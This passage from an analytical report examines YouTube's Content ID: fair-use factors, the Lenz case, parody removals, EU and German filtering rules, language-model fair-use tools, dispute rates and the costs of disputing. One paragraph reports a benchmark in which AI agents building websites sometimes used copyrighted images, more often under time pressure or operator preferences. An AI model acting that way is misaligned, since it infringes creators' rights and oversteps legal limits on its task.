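An average of 2.5% could also mislead YouTube about how well the system treats uploaders. In the example, a person who uploads free classical recordings has a 45% chance of a false claim on each one, but such uploads are so rare that the average stays low. Halving that risk would lower the false share of all claims from 2.5% to 1.3%, which YouTube might reasonably see as a small improvement to a system that already worked. If YouTube measured errors separately for uploads of free music, the same change would look like one of the most useful it could make.

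## Whether a matching system can recognise fair use and other lawful copying

The audit of Content ID left out fair use. Fair use depends on how much of the material matches, but also on why the uploader copied it and how the copy affects the owner's market. The US Supreme Court said in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another.

### The four factors

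American judges decide fair use by weighing the four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act. The Act does not specify how much weight each factor gets or set a threshold for finding a use fair.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask whether the new work is "transformative", meaning that it adds something with a further purpose or a different character. A song's fingerprint contains no information about why someone copied the song. YouTube has some relevant facts, such as the video's title, its captions and whether the channel shares in advertising income. But commercial copying can be fair, and most professional critics earn money from their reviews.

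The next factor is the nature of the copied work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones, and unpublished works more than published ones. YouTube could record this once for each reference file. For pop music, it wouldn't help much in telling critics from pirates, because nearly every song in the library is both creative and published.

Fingerprinting is most useful for the third factor, the amount and substantiality of the portion used. Content ID can measure how many seconds match and what share of the song they make up, but substantiality is harder to judge. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because those words were the heart of the book. But parodists often need to copy the most famous part so that the audience recognises the target. Even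 the third factor therefore depends on the purpose of the copying.

The last factor is the effect on the market for the original. A judge has to consider whether people would watch the video instead of buying or streaming the song, and whether the video's use of the song replaces a licence the owner would normally sell. Complete sales data wouldn't settle this, because the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that sales lost to harsh criticism don't count as market harm.

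### Twenty seconds in two videos

Suppose a critic posts a video about a 200-second song. She plays 20 seconds of the chorus, then spends 40 seconds explaining which older hit it resembles. Another uploader plays the same 20 seconds, then spends 40 seconds asking people to subscribe to his channel.

| Factor | The review | The re-upload | Does the song's fingerprint differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criticism | Lets people enjoy the chorus | No |
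| Nature of the work | Creative and published | Creative and published | No |
| Amount | 10% of the song, which she needs to make her point | 10% of the song, with no new purpose | No |
| Market | Unlikely to replace a stream | May replace some streams | No |

The review is probably fair use and the re-upload probably isn't. If the second uploader had posted only the chorus, a simple rule would have flagged his video, because the match would have filled all of it. With forty seconds of chatter added, the rule fails, and the difference between the two videos lies in what the speakers are talking about.

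This limits the accuracy of any filter that uses only the match. Let q be the share of lawful reviews among all uploads with the same match result, such as 20 seconds of a song in a minute of video. The filter has to treat all these uploads alike. If it claims them all, it is wrong about a share q, and if it claims none, it is wrong about the remaining 1 − q. Its lowest possible error rate on these uploads is therefore the smaller of q and 1 − q, even with better fingerprinting.

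The operator still has to choose which mistake to make. Let L be the cost of a wrongful claim on a review and C the cost of sparing a re-upload. Claiming everything is cheaper when

(1 − q) × C > q × L, or q < C ÷ (C + L).

If the two mistakes count equally, the filter should claim these uploads as long as fewer than half are reviews. If a wrongful claim counts three times as much, the limit falls to a quarter. If the critic's loss has no weight (L = 0), the filter should claim them even if 99% are lawful. The same technology can therefore be good or bad for critics, depending on how much weight the operator's objective gives their losses.

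### The dancing baby

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second video of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which administered Prince's publishing rights, sent YouTube a takedown notice listing the video and more than 200 others. YouTube removed it in early June. Universal objected to Lenz's first counter-notification because it lacked the required statement about perjury, so she found a lawyer who would work for free and sent another. The video went back up in mid-July, and Lenz sued Universal for misrepresentation.

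In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Lenz that a copyright holder must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. The sender has to state a good-faith belief that the law doesn't authorise the use, and the law does authorise fair use.

The duty is weaker than it sounds because the test of good faith is subjective. A copyright holder who honestly believes that a video isn't fair use has complied, even if that belief is unreasonable. The judges wrote that they were "in no position to dispute" such a belief even if they would have reached the opposite conclusion. Only someone who skips the question, or pretends to have considered it, risks having to pay damages. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ho, Colby and Fisher, 2025) calls the safeguard largely ineffective because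 an uploader has to prove what the sender was thinking. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018, before a jury had decided what Universal believed.

In the original *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* opinion (2015), the court also discussed software. It wrote, "without passing judgment", that algorithms appeared to be a valid middle ground for considering fair use at scale. Its example was a program that sends notices automatically if three conditions hold:

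1. The picture matches a copyrighted work.
2. The sound matches the same work.
3. Nearly the whole upload consists of that one work.

People would check whatever the program left over. The example came from a brief filed by three groups supporting Lenz. This approach would have spared many critics from automated takedowns, since a review is rarely a near-complete copy.

In March 2016 the court deleted the passage. WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016), a law firm's note on the change, lists the other deletions, including a statement that consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive". The court did not replace the deleted text, so the amended opinion neither approves nor forbids using software to consider fair use, and it no longer specifies how carefully copyright holders must consider it.

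A person rather than software picked out Lenz's video. Sean Johnson, an assistant in Universal's legal department, searched YouTube for Prince's songs every day and watched the results. He was told to look for videos in which the song was recognisable and was the focus, and to leave alone those with a second or less of music or hopelessly distorted sound. Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, pointed out that these instructions covered "significant use" but not the purpose of the video or its effect on the market. Johnson was applying roughly the same test as fingerprint matching, and human review doesn't help identify fair use if the reviewer follows the same criteria as the software.

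The duty in *Lenz* also applies to the statement that a takedown notice must contain. An automatic Content ID claim contains no such statement, so the ruling doesn't obviously cover the great majority of copyright actions on YouTube.

### What happened to 1,839 parodies

Parody is a good test of whether enforcement follows the legal factors, because a parodist copies openly and often has a strong defence. In *This Video is Unavailable*, Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube for almost five years. They chose the videos at random from 8,299 parodies of songs recently in the British charts. Research assistants rated each video for qualities such as production values and how harshly it criticised the original, and other researchers later checked whether it was still available.

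| Date of check | Removed for copyright since January 2012 | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 265 | 14.4% |
| December 2016 | 606 | 32.9% |

They then estimated how each feature of a parody changed its risk of removal at any given time, holding the other features constant. Using the original sound recording raised the risk by about 24%, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 52%. More popular parodies survived longer, as did better-made ones. Parodies of rock songs had a 44% lower risk than parodies of pop songs.

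Parodies that harshly criticised the original were not at greater risk of removal. The estimated risk was lower for the harshest parodies, but only about 28 videos fell into that category, so the difference could be due to chance. Record companies and publishers had told the British government that parody could damage artists' reputations and the integrity of their work. If these concerns had driven removals, the harshest parodies should have been removed most often.

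Fingerprints detect copied sound, and Erickson and Kretschmer think Content ID probably explains the effect of copied sound on removals. That would also explain why skilled parodists fared better, since some of them perform the music themselves. The data can't confirm this explanation, because the message on a missing video didn't show whether Content ID or a formal notice had removed it.

The 32.9% isn't an error rate, because some of the videos were labelled "parody" but didn't mock anything, and others may have been plain copies or karaoke. British law had no exception for parody until October 2014, and the researchers checked from a British internet address, so videos blocked in Britain but visible elsewhere also counted as unavailable. In other ways the figure understates what happened to parodists, because it leaves out videos that YouTube removed before January 2012 and counts a parody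 as surviving if it stayed up while a label took its advertising income.

### The European rules

American law requires whoever sends a takedown notice to consider whether the copying is lawful. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, platforms are expected to filter uploads, but the filtering must not block lawful ones. Uploaders must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche.

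Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty, arguing that it threatened freedom of expression. The Court refused in April 2022. It accepted that large platforms have to use automatic recognition tools and that checking uploads before publication restricts expression, but it found the restriction justified because of the safeguards in Article 17. The Court also said that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression, and that the law can't oblige platforms to block material if they would have to assess its legality independently.

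On that reasoning, a European filter may block a whole film but shouldn't automatically block the critic's minute-long video, because matching can't distinguish that video from the re-upload. The Court didn't say how many mistakes an adequate filter may make.

Germany turned the principle into rules that a computer can apply. Under its 2021 law on platforms' copyright liability, an upload is presumed lawful and goes online if it uses less than half of someone else's work, combines it with other material, and either borrows only a minor amount or is marked by the uploader as legally permitted. Minor means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image, in an upload that makes little or no money. Photographs are exempt from the half limit and may appear whole. The rights holder can complain, and the platform then has a week to decide. A trusted rights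 holder can have the upload blocked at once if a person has checked it and the commercial damage would be serious.

Both of the invented videos exceed 15 seconds, so neither counts as minor. The critic can mark hers as a quotation, and it goes online. The other uploader could falsely mark his the same way, but the law lets platforms withdraw the option from people who misuse it. The mark gives the uploader's reason for using the song, which the fingerprint can't provide. The system accepts this reason without proof, much as it accepts a claimant's declaration of ownership.

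The 15-second limit is a sorting rule and doesn't define what is lawful. Shorter clips can infringe. In 1997, for example, the composers of the German song "Nur mir" looped a two-second rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall", and the band sued. The case reached the Court of Justice again after Germany adopted an exception for pastiche in 2021. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the directive required this exception only for certain online uses, but Germany applied it generally.

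The Court ruled in April 2026. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work but is noticeably different from it, and uses some of that work's characteristic elements to enter into a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue" with it. The dialogue may be an imitation of style, a tribute, a joke or a criticism. Hidden imitation and plagiarism don't qualify. The German court still had to apply this definition to "Nur mir".

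The creator's intentions don't matter, as long as someone who knows the original would recognise the pastiche. This removes one obstacle for software, which can't know what an uploader intended. But the software would still need to judge whether two pieces of music are in dialogue, and Content ID measures only how much they have in common. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* reports that many commentators welcomed the ruling as a victory for artistic reuse. The ruling came less than two months before 7 June 2026, the earliest date the directive sets for its review by the European Commission. The review could examine how filters treat pastiche, now that the term has a definition.

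### What language models change

Given transcripts of the two invented videos, a current language model could easily detect that one speaker discusses the song and the other asks for subscribers. Fingerprinting can't do this. Machines can therefore now assess much of the first factor, but it is less clear how accurately a model can weigh all four factors together.

Several recent projects address closely related questions. Ho and colleagues built a prototype that searches 209 American fair-use cases, extracts what judges wrote about each factor and drafts an analysis of a new dispute. They found that the precedents it retrieved carried more legal authority than those from an ordinary text search. They also collected 20 complaints that no court had resolved, which are realistic but provide no verdict to check the model's analysis against. A student-style demonstration, Chang, Wei and Wylonis's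 *Fair Use Evaluation Tool*, has a model score a video on each factor from its transcript and a few frames.

*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) tests whether models that read images and text refuse to reproduce copyrighted material. It treats repeating a work as infringement, and summarising or commenting on it as lawful. That distinction is workable for a chatbot, but the critic's video repeats 20 seconds of the song in order to comment on them, so it fits both categories. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) uses models as judges of infringement under EU law. It concludes from earlier work that such judges are more reliable when the prompt states the legal test, splits it into smaller questions and asks for a fixed verdict with reasons.

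A model that can describe the law may still not follow it. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) gave AI agents commercial jobs such as building a website, with both copyrighted and public-domain images to choose from, and the agents sometimes picked copyrighted ones. Among models with downloadable weights, violations rose when the prompt expressed certain preferences or imposed time pressure. This suggests that a model's verdict on fair use could also shift with its operator's instructions, which might be quite different for a record label than for a critic, though the study didn't test enforcement.

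TikTok already uses a model for a related task. *MatchLM2Lite* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each new video with the most similar one already on the platform and flags new videos with "little to no transformative value". TikTok then recommends the flagged videos to fewer people. Trained annotators labelled 800,000 pairs of videos under an internal policy, a large model learned from those labels, and a smaller model learned from the large one. The smaller model handles about 2,800 queries a second. The system applies a rule about originality and does not decide fair use, but it shows that a platform can automate a judgement about what a copy adds.

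It also shows that this judgement is much harder than finding copies. The large model scored over 99 out of 100 on two public tests of copy detection, but 79 on TikTok's own question. The tests use different videos, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Fan and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without any training on TikTok's policy. Fewer than 80% of its flags were correct at every setting. Today's models are far more capable, and GPT-4o wasn't given the audio, so this is weak evidence about what a platform could build now.

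In the small model's test, 4.77% of pairs were real copies. At the setting where 80% of its flags are right, the model finds 67% of the copies. Out of 100,000 pairs, it would flag about 3,990, of which roughly 3,190 would be copies and 800 would be videos that TikTok's own annotators considered original enough. It would miss about 1,580 copies. Fan and colleagues don't disclose the setting TikTok uses in practice.

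Reducing a post's visibility is a milder penalty than blocking it, but an uploader may find it harder to notice. In *Great Disappearance Acts*, Friedmann (2026) objects that platforms which do this quietly give the post's author no fair procedure. A critic at least gets an email when her review receives a Content ID claim, but if the platform makes the review less visible instead, she may never know that a model judged it to be a copy.

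A fair-use model's accuracy is difficult to measure because judges often disagree. In *Campbell*, the trial court found fair use, the appeals court reversed it and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. In *Warhol*, the trial court found fair use and both higher courts rejected it. Cases that reach court are also unusually close or valuable, so a model could do badly on them and still handle everyday reviews well. A more useful test would have several copyright lawyers independently judge a random sample of claimed videos, then compare how often the model disagrees with the lawyers with how often they disagree with one another.

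### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

Defenders of filtering can reply that software doesn't have to decide fair use, because it can handle the obvious copies and pass doubtful cases to a person. The court proposed this in the passage it later deleted from *Lenz*. The number of people required depends on what share of cases are doubtful and how long each one takes to review. The table applies these two factors to the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025 and assumes each reviewer works 2,000 hours a year.

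| Share of claims a person reviews | One minute each | Ten minutes each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 21 staff | 209 | 1,250 |
| 1% | 209 | 2,090 | 12,500 |
| 10% | 2,090 | 20,900 | 125,000 |

Becker's estimate of under a minute was for disputes, where the uploader has already explained the defence. Ten minutes seems more realistic for someone who has to watch a video and work out its purpose. At that speed, reviewing 1% of claims would take about 2,090 people. If each cost $60,000 a year, the total would be $125 million, or about 8% of the roughly $1.5 billion a year that Content ID has recently paid to rights holders. YouTube could afford that, but reviewing 10% of claims would cost about $1.25 billion a year, most of what the system pays out.

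Finding the right 1% to review is harder. Content ID can already send a match to a person when the song's identity is uncertain, but the critic's 20 seconds of clean audio produce a very confident match, so her video wouldn't be sent for review. Using the three conditions in *Lenz* instead would probably send reviewers a large share of Content ID's music claims. The court expected the conditions to leave "minimal remaining content", but most videos with a song in the background have pictures of their own and would fail the first condition.

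A language model could sort the cases better, but its false alarms would take up much of the reviewers' time. Suppose that 3% of claims hit lawful reviews, parodies and lessons, and that a model flags 90% of these along with 5% of the rest. It would send 189 million claims a year to reviewers, of which about 68 million would concern lawful videos. At ten minutes per claim, this would require nearly 16,000 reviewers. The model would also miss about 7.5 million lawful videos, and the claims on them would stand. Halving the false alarms would reduce the number of reviewers needed by about 5,000. A platform that pays for the reviewing therefore has a reason to make the model less sensitive, which would leave claims on more lawful videos.

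Asking uploaders, as Germany does, takes less work because someone who made a parody already knows it is one. Many people won't know the law or will be afraid to invoke it, and some will abuse the option. But YouTube could compare the uploader's mark with a model's classification of the transcript. If both identified the video as a review, YouTube could leave the video and its income alone until the claimant had explained why it wasn't fair use. Reviewers would then see mainly the cases where the mark and the classification differed, and they would need better instructions than Sean Johnson had.

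## What the low rate of disputes shows

Uploaders dispute about one Content ID claim in 200, but people have many reasons for leaving a wrong claim alone. The low rate is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the system's defenders assume when they take it as a sign that nearly all the other claims are right.

### The rate since 2021

YouTube (2021), in its first copyright transparency report, counted 722,649,569 Content ID claims and 3,698,019 disputes in the first half of that year. For 2025, TorrentFreak gives YouTube's figures as 2.5 billion claims and 12,840,608 disputes. In both periods, 0.51% of claims were disputed.

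| Period | Claims | Disputes | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 722.6 million | 3.70 million | 0.51% |
| Second half of 2023 | 1,016 million | 4.18 million | 0.41% |
| All of 2025 | 2,503 million | 12.84 million | 0.51% |

In between, the rate fell to 0.41% in late 2023 and was back to roughly 0.54% in 2024. YouTube counted the disputes for early 2021 in July of that year, when claims made in late June were about a month old at most. For late 2023, it waited three months after the period ended. Later disputes probably brought the final rate for early 2021 a little above 0.51%.

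These are shares of claims, not of people, and one video can receive several claims. In these shares, every response except a dispute counts as acceptance. If an uploader gets rid of a claim by cutting out the matched part, YouTube counts the claim as unchallenged. Since March 2021 YouTube has also warned uploaders about likely claims before they publish, so a critic who shortens a lawful clip at that stage is not counted in the disputes.

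### Which claims people challenge

YouTube is a better place to study objections than Google's search engine, because the search engine has no uploader to alert when it removes a link (IPWatchdog, 2016).

YouTube uploaders object to removals at a far higher rate than to Content ID claims. In 2025, they filed about 267,000 counter-notifications, contesting 9.9% of web-form removals. That rate was over 5% in early 2021 and 7.5% in late 2023, so it has roughly doubled, while the dispute rate for Content ID claims has hardly changed.

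In late 2023, uploaders sent counter-notifications against 1.8% of removals made through the Copyright Match Tool and 1.5% of those made through the Enterprise Webform. Removals through either tool or the open web form can bring a strike, so the penalty doesn't explain why the open web form drew five times as many objections as the Enterprise Webform. The open web form also attracts the most false ownership claims. Objections therefore seem to partly reflect errors, but they don't provide a precise count. YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of counter-notifications to the claimant in that period. Some of the others were incomplete, and some gave reasons with no legal weight, such as having credited the copyright owner.

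The Enterprise Webform and Content ID are both mostly for professional claimants, but a removal through the webform usually harms the uploader more than a Content ID claim does. Uploaders objected to these removals at more than three times the rate they objected to Content ID claims. The videos also differ, which could explain some of the gap, but it suggests that people object more when they have more to lose.

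Uploaders also dispute a larger share of the claims that rights holders make by hand than of automatic ones. In 2024 they disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. YouTube has pointed to the low rate of disputes over claims made by tools that detect copies automatically.

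Manual claims may involve harder cases than automatic ones, so a difference in their dispute rates doesn't show that software judges better than people. Rights holders use manual claims for videos the software missed, which YouTube says can happen because the uploader disguised the copy or used the work only briefly. A brief use is more likely to be a quotation in a review. Manual claims are also too rare to affect the total number of disputes much, since they produced about 78,000 in 2024, compared with about 12 million from automatic claims.

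### Reasons to leave a claim alone

The simplest explanation for an undisputed claim is that it is correct. Someone who uses a hit song in a holiday video usually has nothing to dispute, and the audit by Arnórsson and colleagues found that Content ID nearly always identifies commercial songs correctly. Cases like this probably account for most undisputed claims, but it is hard to tell how many of the rest are wrong.

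Many uploaders, such as hobbyists outside the Partner Program, also lose no money when a claimant runs ads on their videos, and may not think a dispute is worth the trouble. Others may have abandoned their channels years before a scan of old videos led to a claim. This explanation is plausible, but readers can't check it against YouTube's 2021 report, which separates disputes by whether the claim was automatic or manual, but not by whether the uploader could earn from the video.

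Some people don't understand the claims they receive. Copyright Evidence Wiki's *Fiesler and Zacher (2021) 2*, a summary of a large survey of fan creators, reports that about 75% were unfamiliar with the DMCA and that even those who knew of it couldn't describe it properly. An uploader doesn't need to know the statute to dispute a Content ID claim, but does need some idea of whether the use was lawful. Ignorance can also lead to bad disputes, as it did for the people who thought that crediting the owner was enough.

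Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, studied whether takedown notices discourage lawful activity online, using a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 people and an analysis of 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received notices. Penney concluded that the notices may have chilling effects across a range of activities, that women and poorer people are probably affected more, and that telling people about their legal rights can reduce the effect. That information shouldn't make much difference if people kept quiet only because they knew they were in the wrong. But the study was about formal notices, which are more intimidating than a Content ID claim, and being discouraged from posting isn't the same as failing to dispute a claim.

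### Fear and resignation

In *Copyright Gossip*, Kaye and Gray (2021) analysed 144 English-language videos in which YouTube creators talked about copyright between 2017 and 2019. False claims came up in 57 of them. In 24, the creator said there was no point in disputing a claim because the claimant decides the dispute. One compared this to letting a murderer rule on his own guilt. In 12 videos, the creator advised editing the work instead, whether or not the claim was justified. Another creator gave in to a claim and left popular videos up without earning from them, because uploading them again would have lost all their views.

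The creators were right about who decides disputes but, on average, too pessimistic about the result. Uploaders won about two-thirds of disputes in 2025. People who disputed probably had better cases than those who didn't, so this rate doesn't show how the others would have done.

Fear of a strike is a related reason not to dispute a claim, because a claimant who rejects the uploader's objections can ask for a formal removal. By July 2021, YouTube had recorded 38,864 removals from the 3.7 million disputes made in the first half of that year, or about 1%. That is a small risk, but the income from one video may not seem worth any risk to the channel. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* also warns that an uploader can't cancel a dispute after submitting it.

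Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, attributed the "remarkably low" number of counter-notifications it received to fear of expensive lawsuits (*dmca section 512 study*, 2017). More than a third of the takedown notices it received had missing, wrong or unclear information. Automattic has sued people over false notices, so it isn't a neutral observer. But fear of court can't explain why the rate for YouTube's Content ID is so much lower than the rate for its web form. Uploaders file counter-notifications about 19 times as often per case as Content ID disputes, even though only a counter-notification requires them to accept a court's jurisdiction.

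Public complaints are another source of evidence, and most mention strikes. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein analysed 135 complaint videos from 2019 to 2023 in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*. Strikes came up in 106 of the videos, manual claims in 67 and automated claims in only 34. Creators criticised the appeals system in 46 videos and raised privacy concerns in 13, since a formal appeal can require them to give the claimant their name and address.

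Neither set of videos can show how common these reasons are. The researchers searched for people talking about copyright trouble, who are more likely to have a grievance. More than half of the complaint videos also discussed appealing, so the people who made them poorly represent uploaders who never respond. Hobbyists are unlikely to make a video about an ordinary Content ID claim that costs them nothing.

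### An experiment on giving up

Experimenters can measure the error rate separately from the complaint rate because they know which decisions are wrong. For *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) had 148 students at Tilburg University play a game in pairs. One player represented a platform and the other a creator, though the instructions didn't mention platforms or creators.

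The platform player had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, and the creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze. Answering yes meant taking the content down, and yes was the wrong answer for half the mazes. The platform player risked losing earnings by wrongly leaving content up, but not by wrongly removing it, which imitates a platform's position under the safe-harbour rules.

A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens. Objecting cost another 2, and there was only a 25% chance that the platform player would get to reconsider. Even a creator who was certain that the platform player would back down could therefore expect to recover only 0.25 × 4 = 1 token, less than the 2 spent on objecting. Creators who cared only about money should have stayed silent, however many takedowns were wrong.

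Half the groups later gained access to an outside review. A creator whose objection had failed could pay 5 more tokens to take the case to a body that always decided correctly. Winning brought 8 tokens and reversed the 4-token loss, so a creator who was right and used the review ended up 5 tokens ahead of one who did nothing (8 + 4 − 2 − 5 = 5). The table covers the last 15 rounds, when the players knew the game.

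| | Without outside review | With outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns that were wrong | 46% | 40% |
| Takedowns the creator challenged | 12% | 44% |
| Cases decided correctly in the end | 58% | 75% |

The share of takedowns that creators challenged nearly quadrupled, while the share that were wrong changed only slightly. In this game, the complaint rate depended mainly on whether creators gained by complaining. Without the review, creators challenged 20% of takedowns in the first 15 rounds, then learned to challenge fewer.

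This is good evidence that a low complaint rate can coexist with many errors, but it can't show that this is happening on YouTube. Fiala and Husovec chose the costs and the 25% chance themselves, partly to imitate how little attention platforms give to objections. YouTube charges nothing for a dispute, and most disputes succeed, so uploaders there have more reason to object than the students did.

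The experiment also tests only one reason people don't object, which is that they expect to fail. Fiala and Husovec list three others: creators may think the content isn't worth the effort, assume that the platform and the claimant know the law better, or fear retaliation, such as the platform quietly showing their work to fewer people.

### How many claims could be wrong

In 2025, uploaders disputed 0.51% of claims and won 67.42% of those disputes, so they successfully disputed about 0.35% of all claims, or 8.7 million. Let e be the share of all claims that are wrong, and d the share of wrong claims that uploaders successfully dispute. If every successful dispute concerned a wrong claim, then

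e × d = 0.35%, so e = 0.35% ÷ d.

YouTube's figures supply the 0.35% but not d, and the answer depends heavily on d.

| Wrong claims that uploaders successfully dispute (d) | Share of all claims that are wrong (e) | Wrong claims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.7% | 17 million |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 87 million |
| One in fifty | 17% | 433 million |

These are illustrations, because nobody has measured d for Content ID. The 17% is no more an estimate than the 0.7% is.

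The dispute figures give a rough minimum of 0.35% for the share of claims that are wrong. Even that is uncertain, because some of the claims that lapsed when the claimant didn't answer may have been valid. The figures give no useful maximum, since the total would be 99.8% if every undisputed claim were wrong. That total is absurd, but we know this from how much commercial music people upload, not from the dispute rate.

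If 3% of music uploads were free for anyone to use, the audit's error rates would imply that about 2.5% of claimed uploads have false claims. If the same share of all claims were wrong, uploaders would be successfully disputing about one wrong claim in seven. That rate seems believable, but the comparison is rough and doesn't confirm either number, since the 3% was a guess too.

The average value of d can also hide who is losing money. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 wrong claims fall on uploaders who earn advertising income, and that they successfully dispute half. The other 900 fall on hobbyists, who successfully dispute one in fifty. That makes 68 corrected claims and 932 uncorrected ones, but only 50 of the uncorrected claims take income from an uploader. If the uploaders who earn income were instead the ones who rarely disputed, because they feared for their channels, the same number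 of uncorrected claims would do much more damage. Estimating the harm therefore requires knowing why uploaders don't dispute, as well as how many don't.

The dispute rate would also be a poor target for YouTube. A longer form or a more frightening warning would reduce disputes without correcting any claims, and the system would appear to have improved. A clearer form might help uploaders but raise the rate.

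### Replacing the guess

YouTube could estimate e directly by having independent copyright lawyers review a random sample of claims, including undisputed ones. A sample of 400 would be enough to distinguish the table's middle row from its bottom row. The margin of error would be about 1.8 percentage points if 3.5% of claims were wrong, and about 3.7 points if 17% were. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point at the 3.5% error rate would take about 5,200 claims.

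The lawyers would need the video, the reference file and the claimant's proof of ownership, which outsiders can't normally get. They would also disagree about whether some uses are fair, so the result should be reported as a range. Arnórsson and colleagues didn't need to see private contracts because they uploaded music whose copyright status they knew. But this method measures errors only on the music chosen for the test, and it can't show how ordinary uploaders respond to a wrong claim, because the researchers upload the music themselves.

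To learn about d, YouTube could survey a random sample of people who received a claim and didn't dispute it. The survey would ask whether they saw the notice, whether they had made or licensed the material, what they stood to lose and why they did nothing. Some people wrongly believe that any short clip is legal, so their answers alone wouldn't show whether a claim was valid. Lawyers could review the same people's claims to separate those who accepted a valid claim from those who had good grounds for a dispute but didn't file one. The results could still be biased, because people who ignore copyright notices may also ignore surveys.

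For a cheaper test, YouTube could tell a random group of uploaders in their notices, in plain words, when copying is lawful and that about two-thirds of disputes succeed. It could then compare them with uploaders who got the usual notice. If the extra disputes mostly failed on review, uploaders who hadn't been disputing their claims were probably right to accept them. If the extra disputes succeeded about as often as existing ones do, many wrong claims were going undisputed under the usual notice.

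## What happens to uploaders who dispute a claim

An uploader who disputes a Content ID claim is asking the claimant to withdraw it. The claimant decides both the dispute and any appeal. YouTube says the process has to work this way because the company doesn't know who licensed what and can't determine whether a use is fair. That explanation is reasonable for a critic's review. It is less so when a publisher claims the composition in a cellist's performance of Bach, since the composer's date of death would be enough to show that the copyright has expired.

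### From dispute to lawsuit

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | What the uploader risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The claimant | 30 days | A removal request, which the claimant can file at any time |
| Appeal | The claimant | 7 days | Losing the video and getting a strike |
| Formal removal request | YouTube, which checks that the request is valid | Immediate, or 7 days' notice if the claimant chooses | The same |
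| Counter-notification | YouTube, which decides whether to forward it | The claimant then has 10 business days to start legal action | Giving the claimant a name and address, and being sued |
| Lawsuit | A court | No fixed limit | Damages and legal costs |

If the cellist disputes the publisher's claim, the publisher can release the claim, reinstate it, let it expire without responding, or go straight to a formal removal request. If the publisher reinstates it, the cellist can appeal, though she may first have to complete a one-time verification, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*.

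The publisher can't reinstate the claim a second time and must file a removal request to pursue it. YouTube argues that this legal step makes claimants look more carefully. The cellist also has more to lose at this stage, because a valid request takes down a video that the original claim had left up.

The publisher can schedule the removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by deleting the video or cancelling her appeal. If she cancels, the publisher keeps the claim and she can't appeal it again.

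If YouTube removes the video, the uploader can send a counter-notification. YouTube may then restore the video unless the claimant shows within 10 US business days that they have taken legal action, according to its page *About copyright removal requests*. That usually means a lawsuit, but YouTube may also accept a complaint to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal at the U.S. Copyright Office.

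A claimant can take up to 30 days over the dispute, 7 over the appeal and about 14 over the counter-notification, or about 51 in total. The total was about 74 until September 2022, when YouTube cut the time for appeals from 30 days to 7. YouTube also began letting eligible uploaders skip the dispute stage if a claim blocks their video. This saves up to 30 days, but the uploader risks a strike sooner.

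### Who holds the advertising income

Disputed videos once earned nothing for anyone. In 2016 YouTube acknowledged that this was especially frustrating when a claim turned out to be wrong and the video had drawn its views in the first few days. It promised to let disputed videos keep earning.

Ads now run during a dispute if both the uploader and the claimant want them, and YouTube holds the money for whoever wins. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if the uploader disputes within five days of the claim, YouTube holds all the income from the first day of the claim. If the uploader disputes later, the claimant receives what the video has already earned, and YouTube holds only what it earns from the date of the dispute.

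The same five-day limit applies again if the claimant rejects the dispute, and an uploader who doesn't appeal in that time loses all the income YouTube has held up to then. Someone who spends a week deciding whether to risk a strike can therefore win the appeal and still lose a month's income. YouTube also leaves the disputed income out of the uploader's statistics until after the case ends, so the uploader must decide without knowing how much money is involved.

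### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on how quickly a video earns its money. As an illustration, suppose a video would earn $1,000 over its lifetime and the income still to come halves every h days. By day t it has earned

1,000 × (1 − 2^(−t/h)) dollars.

A review of a new film might have an h of 3 days, and a cello lesson an h of 30 days. These values are invented. The table assumes that the claim arrives on the day of publication, that the uploader eventually wins, and that viewers who find the video missing don't come back.

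| What happens | Film review loses | Cello lesson loses |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant runs ads; uploader disputes within five days | $0 | $0 |
| Claimant runs ads; uploader disputes on day 7 | $802 | $149 |
| Claim blocks the video; uploader goes straight to appeal, and the claim expires after 7 days | $802 | $149 |
| Claimant has the video removed; YouTube restores it after 14 days | $961 | $276 |
| Claim blocks the video; uploader disputes, and the claim expires after 30 days | $999 | $500 |

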